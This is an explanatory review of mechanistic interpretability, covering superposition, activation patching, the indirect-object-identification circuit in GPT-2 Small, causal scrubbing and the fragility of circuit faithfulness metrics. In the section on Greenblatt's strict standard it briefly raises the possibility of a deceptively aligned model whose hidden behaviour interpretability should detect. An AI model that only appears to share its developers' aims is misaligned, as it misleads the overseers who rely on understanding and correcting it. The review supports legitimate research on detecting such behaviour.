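# What counts as success in mechanistic interpretability: explaining one task or explaining the whole model

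## What there is to explain in a neural network, and how much of it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Such a network is a long series of additions and multiplications, and an automatic training process sets the numbers in it, called parameters. Engineers write the training process and can inspect every parameter afterwards, but nobody designs the procedure the finished network uses to complete a sentence or translate a word.

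Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do not agree on when they have succeeded. Neel Nanda, one of the best-known in the field, said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the core aim is to take a single finished network and understand it, even if this takes a lot of time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. An engineer who can use that knowledge to repair one fault meets this definition, but may be far from able to predict the network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

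### The parts of a language model

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers and produces a probability for every token that might come next.

Researchers call the vector at a given position, as it moves up the layers, the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds its own result back in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the stream at any layer as a running total, which comes to this (leaving out a rescaling step):

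$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting vector for the token, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ is what the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of that layer adds. Because these contributions are summed, a researcher can remove one and measure the effect, though this also changes what later components add.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted blend of information from them, and adds the blend to the residual stream at that token's position. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a simple function to it, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The resulting number sets how strongly the neuron adds its own vector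 to the stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how attention and MLPs work together: after attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, an MLP layer can combine them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for each possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

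GPT-2 Small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

### Features, circuits and experiments on them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or the current word naming a landmark. Researchers often look for features as directions in the space of activations, which are the numbers that the model's components produce on a particular input. The further an activation vector extends along the "landmark" direction, the more strongly that feature is present. The concept is not fully settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls it central yet elusive, and defines features as units of representation that do not split into simpler independent factors, whether or not people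 have a word for them.

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular computation. Researchers test such claims with experiments such as ablation, in which they overwrite the output of one part with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with the value the part had on another input, and check how the prediction changes. Activation patching is the version that uses values from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a previous run. It is also called causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention.

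*PatchLens* (2026), a paper on teaching these tools to non-experts, gives a small example with three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which it predicts "Paris", and saves its activations. In the second run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the model predicts "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the prediction shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information is elsewhere.

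Researchers sweep the patch across layers and positions. At the last position, the word "in", a patch before the first layer changes almost nothing, because both prompts end in the same word. A patch after the last layer has to give "Paris", because the model computes its prediction from that vector. Somewhere between, attention heads move the information about the landmark to the word "in", and the sweep shows where. It does not explain why the model names a city at all, because both prompts call for a city and a patch can only detect what differs between the two inputs.

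### Why a neuron may not be a natural unit

Many neurons represent more than one feature, which makes a network harder to explain. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to images of cats and to images of cars. Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads are also polysemantic, so studying larger components does not get rid of the problem.

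The most influential explanation is the superposition hypothesis, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, the activations of two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features could be placed in it at 120 degrees to one another. When only one feature is present, the reading along each of the other two directions is −0.5 (the cosine of 120 degrees), and a function that turns negative values into zero removes this error. When two features occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. This seldom happens if features are rare, so the network can store the third feature with little error. With more neurons the gain is much larger, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

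Superposition is still a disputed hypothesis. Bereska and Gavves list other possible sources of polysemantic neurons: the features may be perpendicular to one another but not aligned with the neurons, or noise during training may spread one feature over several neurons. A research note on the forum LessWrong, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, makes a similar distinction and adds the case of features that are not directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, object that researchers have mostly studied superposition in idealised settings where features are sparse and uncorrelated. In real text, features are often correlated ("doctor" and "hospital" turn up together). Studies in 2026 that examine the neurons of large language models one by one have added to the dispute.

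### Four scopes of explanation

How much of a neural network an explanation covers depends on how many of the network's parts it includes and which inputs it holds for.

| Scope | Parts covered | Inputs covered | What the explanation should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Those that mattered on that prompt | A single text | Why did the model give this output here? |
| One task | The circuit for the task | A chosen set of similar prompts | How does the model produce this behaviour? |
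| One component | A single head, neuron or feature | The full range of texts | What does this part do? |
| Whole model | All or nearly all | The full range of texts | How does the model work? |

Explaining one task on a chosen set of inputs gives task-level understanding. Model-level understanding requires explaining all or nearly all of the model's parts on the full range of its inputs. Research divides in a similar way. Task-focused researchers start from a behaviour and look for the parts that produce it, while feature-focused researchers start from the model's internal units, try to catalogue what they all represent, and study behaviours afterwards.

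An explanation can hold at one scope and fail at a wider one. Suppose a model completes "The opposite of hot is" with "cold", and researchers use patching to find a head, H, that carries information from "hot" to the end of the sentence, and a neuron, N, that raises the score of "cold". The model still answers "cold" when they ablate the other heads and neurons, so H and N give a good explanation of its answer on this prompt.

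They then try 200 prompts about opposites, such as tall and short or early and late. N activates only on the few that concern temperature, so H and N together do not explain the task. The researchers then find 40 neurons that depend on H, each responsible for some family of adjectives. This larger circuit gets 190 of the 200 answers right, and they reasonably claim to have explained how the model produces opposites.

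The researchers label H "the opposites head" and run the model on a million tokens of ordinary text. Most of H's strong activity is in recipes, where it carries the name of an ingredient to the step that uses it. Opposites make up 2% of what it does. The label therefore misdescribes H, even though the circuit correctly explained the task. Even if the researchers found a description of H that fitted both recipes and opposites, a model the size of GPT-2 Small would still have 143 other heads to explain.

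### How good the evidence is, and what it is for

Scope is easy to confuse with strength of evidence. An explanation of a single prompt may rest on a hundred careful interventions, while a claim about what a neuron does on every input may rest on a quick look at the ten texts that activate it most. The usual measure of an explanation's quality is faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit or explanation reproduces the full model's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider this too weak, because two procedures can produce the same outputs in different ways. One program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. They therefore ask that the explanation's intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. The match has to hold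 over a specified distribution of inputs, so even an explanation that passes their test has a scope.

Proof is one of the stricter tests of a mechanistic explanation. Jason Gross, a guest on AXRP's episode *40* (2025), first wanted to use mechanistic explanations to prove things about neural networks. The project ended up using the proofs to measure how good the explanations were.

How much people need explained also depends on their purpose. A scientist may simply want to know what is going on. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares the gain to that of a programmer who switches from printing out scattered values to using a proper debugger, and immediately notices several wrong assumptions. Others want to predict what a model will do on new inputs, or to repair a fault, for which understanding the circuit behind it may be enough. Ruling out hidden harmful behaviour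 requires far more, because it could arise from parts of the model that nobody has examined, however many tasks have been explained well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of an MRI for AI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. People also disagree about whether usefulness should itself be the test of success, a dispute that Google DeepMind's proposal to judge interpretability by its uses has brought into the open.

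### The strictest standard

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave one of the most demanding definitions of model-level success in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), a critique of the field on the AI Alignment Forum.

Greenblatt starts by dividing the model, or its behaviour, into parts, and does not prescribe how. If researchers pick a part at random, they should almost always be able to build a very good understanding of it in isolation, meaning one that accounts for 90% of the optimisation that training applied to the part. What remains unexplained must not be predictably more important than the rest. The pieces must then combine into an overall understanding that people can query, for example to find out whether the model is deceptively aligned (only appears to share its developers' aims).

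The 90% target is harder to reach than it looks. Greenblatt takes it to mean, roughly, that one should be able to use the explanation to build an AI that works as well as the original would have after 90% of its training compute. Suppose a model's loss (its average prediction error) falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Cutting compute by a tenth then raises the loss by only about 0.5%. If the AI built from the explanation had a loss 5% higher than the original's, it would match a model trained with about 38% of the original compute. This is why Greenblatt expects that meeting the target would require explaining well over 99% of the loss.

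The random draw prevents cherry-picking. If researchers draw 59 parts at random and understand every one, they can be 95% confident that they would understand at least 95% of all the parts. They could not infer this from 59 parts they chose because they looked promising. Greenblatt thought the field was very far from the standard in 2023, because researchers explained heavily selected cases, and even there the explanations typically performed worse than much smaller models.

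He also estimated how long a full explanation would be. Human concepts can shorten it, perhaps by a factor of up to 1,000, but for a model with a trillion parameters that still leaves at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. The estimate is on the low side because it assumes about one bit per parameter. No one could read all of that, and Greenblatt allows the overall understanding to be implicit as long as people can get answers from it.

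### Explaining the whole, and starting with a part

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give a philosophical argument for explaining the whole model. In the wider field of explainable AI, researchers typically develop a method for a particular user in a particular situation. One method highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a classification. Another tells people what they would have had to change to get a different decision. Kästner and Crook accept that each method answers its own question, but they argue that the answers remain unconnected, and that collecting more of them does not reveal how the system's internal structure turns inputs into outputs or how the system will behave in untried situations.

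Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label as important does not explain why the model relied on it. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

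Kästner and Crook make this argument against using separate methods for separate contexts, and they recommend mechanistic interpretability as the remedy. I think the same reasoning also applies to a collection of circuits.

A researcher who had identified 200 circuits, each for a different task, would still not know what happens when one prompt activates several of them at once.

The case that Kästner and Crook present as exemplary is narrow. In the online journal *Distill*, Chris Olah and colleagues studied how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. They traced the curve-detecting neurons back through five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, and tested them on natural and synthetic images. Then they set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand and got closely similar responses. This evidence is very strong, but its coverage is modest. Greenblatt estimated that the curve-detector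 work explained about 50% of the loss and probably well under 10% of the optimisation.

Kästner and Crook respond to the worry about size by arguing that the same patterns recur many times within a network, and that a fairly abstract description is enough for some purposes. Their reply is plausible for repairing a network or predicting a known kind of error, but less plausible for Greenblatt's question about deception, where he sees no obvious easier approach for mechanistic work.

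The main reason to start with narrow tasks is that researchers find out sooner when they are wrong. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into splitting the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. A small team can do all of this on a narrow task, because it chooses the prompts, knows the right answers and can measure the result. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, replying to Charbel-Raphaël, made a related argument that practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, reveal mistakes because people who have misunderstood the mechanism will fail at them. He was less keen on more hand analysis of circuits for algorithmic tasks, though he credited it with showing that models often contain several algorithms of different strengths for the same job. He also had some sympathy for the worry that work aimed at practical tasks will leave basic problems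 such as superposition unsolved. Researchers also tend to pick tasks they expect to be able to explain, so their successes are weak evidence about the behaviours they passed over.

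## One behaviour explained: how GPT-2 Small picks the right name

The best-known explanation of a single behaviour in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They chose it partly because it looked explainable. A simple procedure solves it: list the names so far, cross out the one that appears twice, and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that the model does much the same, and they identified the attention heads that carry out each step.

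The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

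### One sentence, one group of heads at a time

The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Wang and colleagues found them by working backwards from the output using path patching. This method changes only what a head sends directly to a chosen destination and holds the other heads at their normal values, whereas in ordinary activation patching, a change to one head can affect everything after it. The replacement values come from a sentence with the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.

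In the first step, two Previous Token Heads attend from "went" to the word before it, the first "John", and copy that word's identity to the position of "went".

At the second "John", two groups of heads detect the repetition in different ways. Three Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Four Induction Heads attend to "went", because the Previous Token Heads have recorded there that the preceding word was "John". Researchers already knew that induction heads help a model continue repeated text by predicting the word that followed last time, which here would be "went". In this circuit, the heads' output serves as a pointer to the first "John" instead.

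The remaining groups work at the final word, "to". Four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend mostly to the second "John" and pick up the information gathered there. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. The S-Inhibition Heads alter the next group's query so that it matches "John" less well, which makes that group attend less to "John".

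Three Name Mover Heads use this altered query. They attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues checked that these heads copy names in general by passing the vectors for many names directly through each head's weights. The input name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

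Two Negative Name Mover Heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to, an effect that later researchers examined on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues discovered the last group, eight Backup Name Mover Heads, by accident. When they disabled all three Name Mover Heads, they expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that this backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

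One experiment shows particularly well how specific the explanation is. The S-Inhibition Heads could be passing on which name to avoid ("John") or which position to avoid (the fourth word). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence with the first two names swapped, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". They saved the output of the S-Inhibition Heads and inserted it into the run on the original sentence. The inserted output still carried the right name to avoid, but the position it carried was now Mary's. The logit difference went from 3.55 in favour of "Mary" to 0.99 in favour of "John". After trying six such combinations, they could summarise the results as

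$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is the same for the name (0 if the name is an unrelated one). For the swapped sentence the formula gives −1.32, which has the right sign and is fairly close to the measured −0.99. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

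The explanation covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs, which hold all the model's neurons, running normally. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but the model could no longer do the task when they removed all of those MLPs. They did not investigate what the MLPs contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. They did the same for heads in the circuit at any word where the circuit gives them no role. Averaging keeps information that is constant across those sentences, such as that a name is due next, and removes information that varies, such as which name. They used averages instead of zeros because zero is an arbitrary value and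 later parts of a model may depend on a head's usual output.

Write $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit, and $F$ for the average logit difference that either produces. Faithfulness asks whether the two are close:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ should be small.}$$

The full model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit scored about 3.10. That is 87% of the full model's score, the figure other researchers usually quote. The circuit makes "Mary" about 22 times as likely as "John", compared with 35 times for the full model.

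A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model does. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit containing one of them would be perfectly faithful, yet it would describe only half of the mechanism. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that the circuit and the model remain similar after researchers remove the same set of parts, $K$, from both:

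$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C.$$

In the example, removing the known route stops the circuit from working and leaves the model unharmed, so the gap is large.

Minimality guards against the opposite fault, a circuit padded with parts that do nothing. For every part $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other parts whose removal makes $v$ matter:

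$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ should be large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}.$$

The set $K$ is needed because the circuit has redundant parts. Removing one Name Mover Head may change little while the others still work, but its contribution shows once they are removed too. Every part of the circuit passed by changing the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, although that is a low bar.

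Completeness was the hardest criterion to meet. The circuit's 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. When they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, the gap between the circuit and the model was small. But when they built up $K$ one head at a time, choosing each head to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). The sets found this way mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues had no explanation for them.

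They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads and kept only the clearer examples of the other groups. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, but removing heads at random or by group showed that it was much less complete. A researcher judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen this circuit, with half as many heads, and missed the backup mechanism.

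### Causal scrubbing

None of these criteria tests whether the researchers have labelled each head's function correctly. A circuit could contain exactly the right heads and pass all three, even if the researchers had misunderstood what every head does. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues worked, introduced a stricter test that also covers the labels. The test turns a hypothesis about a network into a list of changes that should make no difference if the hypothesis is correct, then makes all of them at once.

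Suppose a small network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D outputs whether either check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C play no role. A's output on (5, 6, 7) could then be replaced with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's output could be replaced with its output on any input. Causal scrubbing starts at the network's output and works back towards the input, randomly choosing a permitted replacement at every step. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. If A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 6, replacing its output on 5 with its output on 8 will cause errors.

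For the name circuit, this would mean testing the claim that the Duplicate Token Heads pass on only a position. If the claim is true, replacing their output with their output from a sentence about different people should not affect the model's prediction, as long as the repeated name is in the same place.

Redwood Research replaces a part's output with its output on other inputs (resampling) because researchers who call a part irrelevant usually mean that its output on this particular input carries no information the task needs. The model might still work worse without the part. Replacing the output with an average may also give the model a value that the part never produces on a real input.

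The test gave disappointing results on two small models. A score of 100% means the network's normal performance, and 0% means its performance with the answers shuffled. For a network that checks whether brackets balance, partial hypotheses scored 88% or 84%, and the most detailed one scored 72%. The standard account of induction heads recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer language model. Redwood's researchers raised this to 86% by allowing information to flow along several extra routes.

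Variengien, who co-wrote the name study, also applied causal scrubbing to its circuit. He left every MLP in place and gave the paths outside the circuit inputs from sentences with the same template but different names. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, later called the results for this task "mediocre". In comments on *Causal Scrubbing*, he wrote that such findings had persuaded the team to abandon interpretability a few months later, and that he doubted anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. He also wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the percentages. Nobody had established how useful an explanation is if it recovers, say, half of a model's performance.

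A wrong hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the test data, the method cannot show which of them a part detects. It can also overrate an explanation that ignores parts working against the right answer. Redwood Research gave the Negative Name Mover Heads as an example. These heads lower the score, so leaving them out can make up for other omissions. The 13-head circuit also left them out, which may be why its faithfulness looked so good.

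### How the score depends on the test

The 87% figure comes from one particular way of isolating the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies of this kind and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the name circuit with other reasonable procedures.

Changing the unit of ablation made the largest difference. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. This left every connection between two heads of the circuit intact, including connections outside the circuit, such as a direct one from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Mover Heads. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the signal on each excluded connection, the average rose from 87% to nearly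 150%, according to their forum post of the same title. This is a worse result because 100% would match the full model, and the circuit with only its stated connections separates the two names far more strongly than GPT-2 Small does.

Other choices also affected the score. Using resampled values instead of averages lowered it, and so did replacing the other heads at every word instead of only at the words outside the circuit's description. Sentences that began with the repeated name scored higher than those that began with the other name. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages, perhaps because an average over a few sentences still contains traces of particular wrong names.

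Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they took a percentage for each sentence and averaged those. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two sentences were 4 and 1, and the circuit's were 3 and 2, both would average 2.5 and the circuit would score 100%. The separate percentages would be 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

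Computing the percentage for each sentence separately also showed how much it varies. Some sentences scored over 10,000%. Part of this is an artefact of dividing by small numbers. If the full model barely distinguishes the names in a sentence, with a logit difference of 0.01, a circuit with a difference of 1 scores 10,000%. But the scores for the middle half of the sentences also spanned as much as 50 percentage points, which a few tiny denominators cannot explain. The circuit matches the model well on average but poorly on many individual sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs where the two differ most, and found that the circuit differs from the model even on ordinary sentences from the original task.

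Miller and colleagues concluded that the type of ablation partly determines what the task is. Replacing outputs with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests how the model chooses between names. Setting outputs to zero destroys that information, so a circuit that still works must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. They also studied a circuit that recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. With averages, a model that has lost all information about the player still guesses right a third of the time. With resampling, the circuit's accuracy fell to zero, because the substituted values came from a player of a different sport and pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

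Programs that search for circuits automatically have the same problem, because they need a score to guide the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing several settings of such a search at once produced many different circuits for the name task in GPT-2 Small.

### Context distortion

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that scores often rank circuits in the wrong order even when the test is fixed. The paper attributes this to "context distortion". When researchers replace everything outside a circuit, the heads inside it receive different inputs from the ones they get in normal operation. A circuit may then score well because it happens to work well with the replacement signals, even though it is a worse account of the model than a lower-scoring circuit.

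Geng and colleagues started from published circuits, including the name circuit, which has 963 connections in their version. They made variants by replacing anywhere from one connection to 75% of a circuit's connections with the same number of others. This kept the variants the same size, so none could do better just by containing more of the model. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its next-word probabilities matched the model's. Then they measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts, always with resampled values outside the circuit. They counted a misranking whenever the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed with the model less often.

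For the name task, the results depended heavily on what they used to replace the excluded signals when they calculated the faithfulness score:

| Replacement | Misranked pairs of variants | Average loss of agreement | Misranked pairs of published circuit and variant | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from other prompts | 6.1% | 2.75 points | 4.4% | 0.33 points |
| Averages | 24.7% | 6.27 points | 33.9% | 6.60 points |
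| Zeros | 19.5% | 14.99 points | 3.9% | 1.52 points |

The loss is how many percentage points of agreement a researcher would give up by trusting the score in the misranked cases. With averages, the kind of replacement Wang and colleagues used, the score misranked the circuits in a third of the comparisons with the published one. The problem also affected circuits found by four automatic search methods. Even with resampling, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs on the name task and three other tasks in ordinary language models.

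Some disagreement between the two measures is expected. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 40% and "John" 38%. A circuit that gives them 38% and 40% nearly matches the model's probabilities but picks the wrong name, while one that gives 70% and 10% is far off but picks the right name. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this. Under resampling, the median loss for misranked variants on the four tasks was only one percentage point, though 333 of the 2,879 misrankings had losses of five points or more. The median losses of 3 points with averages and about 14 with zeros are harder to dismiss. However, Geng and colleagues' standard for the better circuit relies on resampling, so it has some distortion too.

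To test their explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's normal signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 of the pairs, the faithfulness score then favoured the circuit that had agreed with the model more often. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which made success easier, but counted a restoration only if it also worked on new prompts. In 60 pairs, they needed to restore only about 5% of the groups of excluded connections, typically the ones leading into a single part of the circuit. This is good evidence that the altered inputs caused these misrankings, but weaker evidence about misrankings in general, because the researchers chose pairs with a clear and persistent error.

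### What a good score still shows

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit's parts are enough to produce most of a behaviour under a particular ablation, on a particular set of inputs. Geng and colleagues tested the published circuit for the name task on new prompts, replacing the signals on every excluded connection with signals from other prompts. The circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 Small on 99% of the new prompts. Variants generally did worse the more of the original circuit they replaced, so the connections that Wang and colleagues identified do matter.

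The score does not show that the circuit is the only good one. One automatic method produced 30 different circuits of the same size for this task, and on average they agreed with the model on 98.07% of prompts. Many of them may overlap with the published circuit, but a one-point difference is a weak reason to call one of them the mechanism. The evidence for the roles Wang and colleagues gave the heads comes more from their targeted experiments. Unlike an overall percentage, swapping the position information and seeing the model change its answer to "John" tests a specific claim about what the S-Inhibition Heads transmit.

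The score also doesn't cover sentences outside the 15 templates, which is why Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) later tested the circuit on altered prompts. Wang and colleagues had already taken a first step by using the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence about the other person, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away, and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They acknowledged that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit. They also could not fully explain the errors, because the S-Inhibition Heads now attended to the second "Mary"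 as well, which never happened in the sentences they had studied.

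## The same circuit on other prompts and other tasks

Crossing out repeated names leaves no answer when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues had seen that GPT-2 Small still gets most such sentences right. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested whether the circuit also gets them right.

They put "Mary was happy" between the two clauses of the usual sentence, so Mary and John each appear twice. In a harder version, they also added "Mary sat on a bench", which makes Mary the most repeated name. A procedure that suppresses the most repeated name should then output "John". They generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the logit difference as before.

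| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model gave "Mary" odds of about 33 to 1 on the original prompts and about 3 to 1 when the name appeared three times. The circuit still gave "Mary" odds of about 24 to 1 on the changed prompts. It solved prompts that its supposed algorithm cannot solve, and it no longer behaved like the model.

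The cause is the averaging that researchers use to isolate a circuit. In the original sentences, "John" was the only repeated name, so the circuit includes paths from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". On the new prompts, which also repeat "Mary", the averaging erases the evidence of that second repetition. The remaining heads detect only the repeated "John" and suppress that name. This happens only in the isolated circuit, and Nainani and colleagues call it S2 Hacking because S2 is their label for the second mention of the subject.

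The attention weights support this explanation. In the full model, one S-Inhibition Head (head 6 of layer 8) attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". Inside the circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention. Two other S-Inhibition Heads attend mostly to "John" in both cases, which may be why the full model still does fairly well.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads. The new circuits added only connections from the extra mentions of Mary, 10 for the second mention and another 10 for the third. The original 110 connections therefore make up 92% of the circuit for two mentions and 85% of the circuit for three. These circuits reach 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference.

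This is good evidence that the model uses the same parts on all three kinds of prompt. It is also evidence that the original account of what those parts do is incomplete. Both names now trigger the repetition detectors, so something else must determine which one the model suppresses. Nainani and colleagues suggest a Previous Token Head in layer 2 that attends mostly to whichever name came first. A preference for the first name cannot pick out the right answer by itself, because the right name comes first in only some of the prompts. The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because more attention to Mary's first mention should strengthen the signal that her name is repeated, and so count against her, but the model did better when Mary came first. Nainani and colleagues left a detailed study of how the model chooses which name to suppress to later work.

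### The same heads in a different task

A circuit may also take part in tasks whose prompts look nothing like the ones used to find it. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the name task with one called Colored Objects. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A worked example comes first so that the model answers with a colour. GPT-2 Small does badly at this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They first confirmed that it contains a version of the name circuit.

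In both tasks, the model has to copy one of several candidates from earlier in the text. Path patching showed that it does so in similar ways. On the colour prompts, some heads detect that "pencil" appears twice, in the list and again in the question. "Content gatherer" heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where mover heads copy "blue" to the output. The main difference is that the model uses the repetition to identify the name to avoid in one task and the object to look up in the other.

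Merullo and colleagues measured the overlap between the two circuits as the number of heads in both, divided by the number in either. This is the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The circuits share 25 heads. Four more (three inhibition heads and one negative mover head) are only in the name circuit, and three (the content gatherers) are only in the colour circuit. The overlap is therefore 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

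Merullo and colleagues also used the name circuit to improve the model's performance on colours. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts but attended to right and wrong colours alike. The researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes.

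The researchers had to know the right answer to aim the heads, so this was not a practical repair. Part of the gain was unsurprising, because the negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Pointing that head alone at wrong answers raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads was more informative. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The account of the name task predicts this effect, which here occurred on prompts that mention no people.

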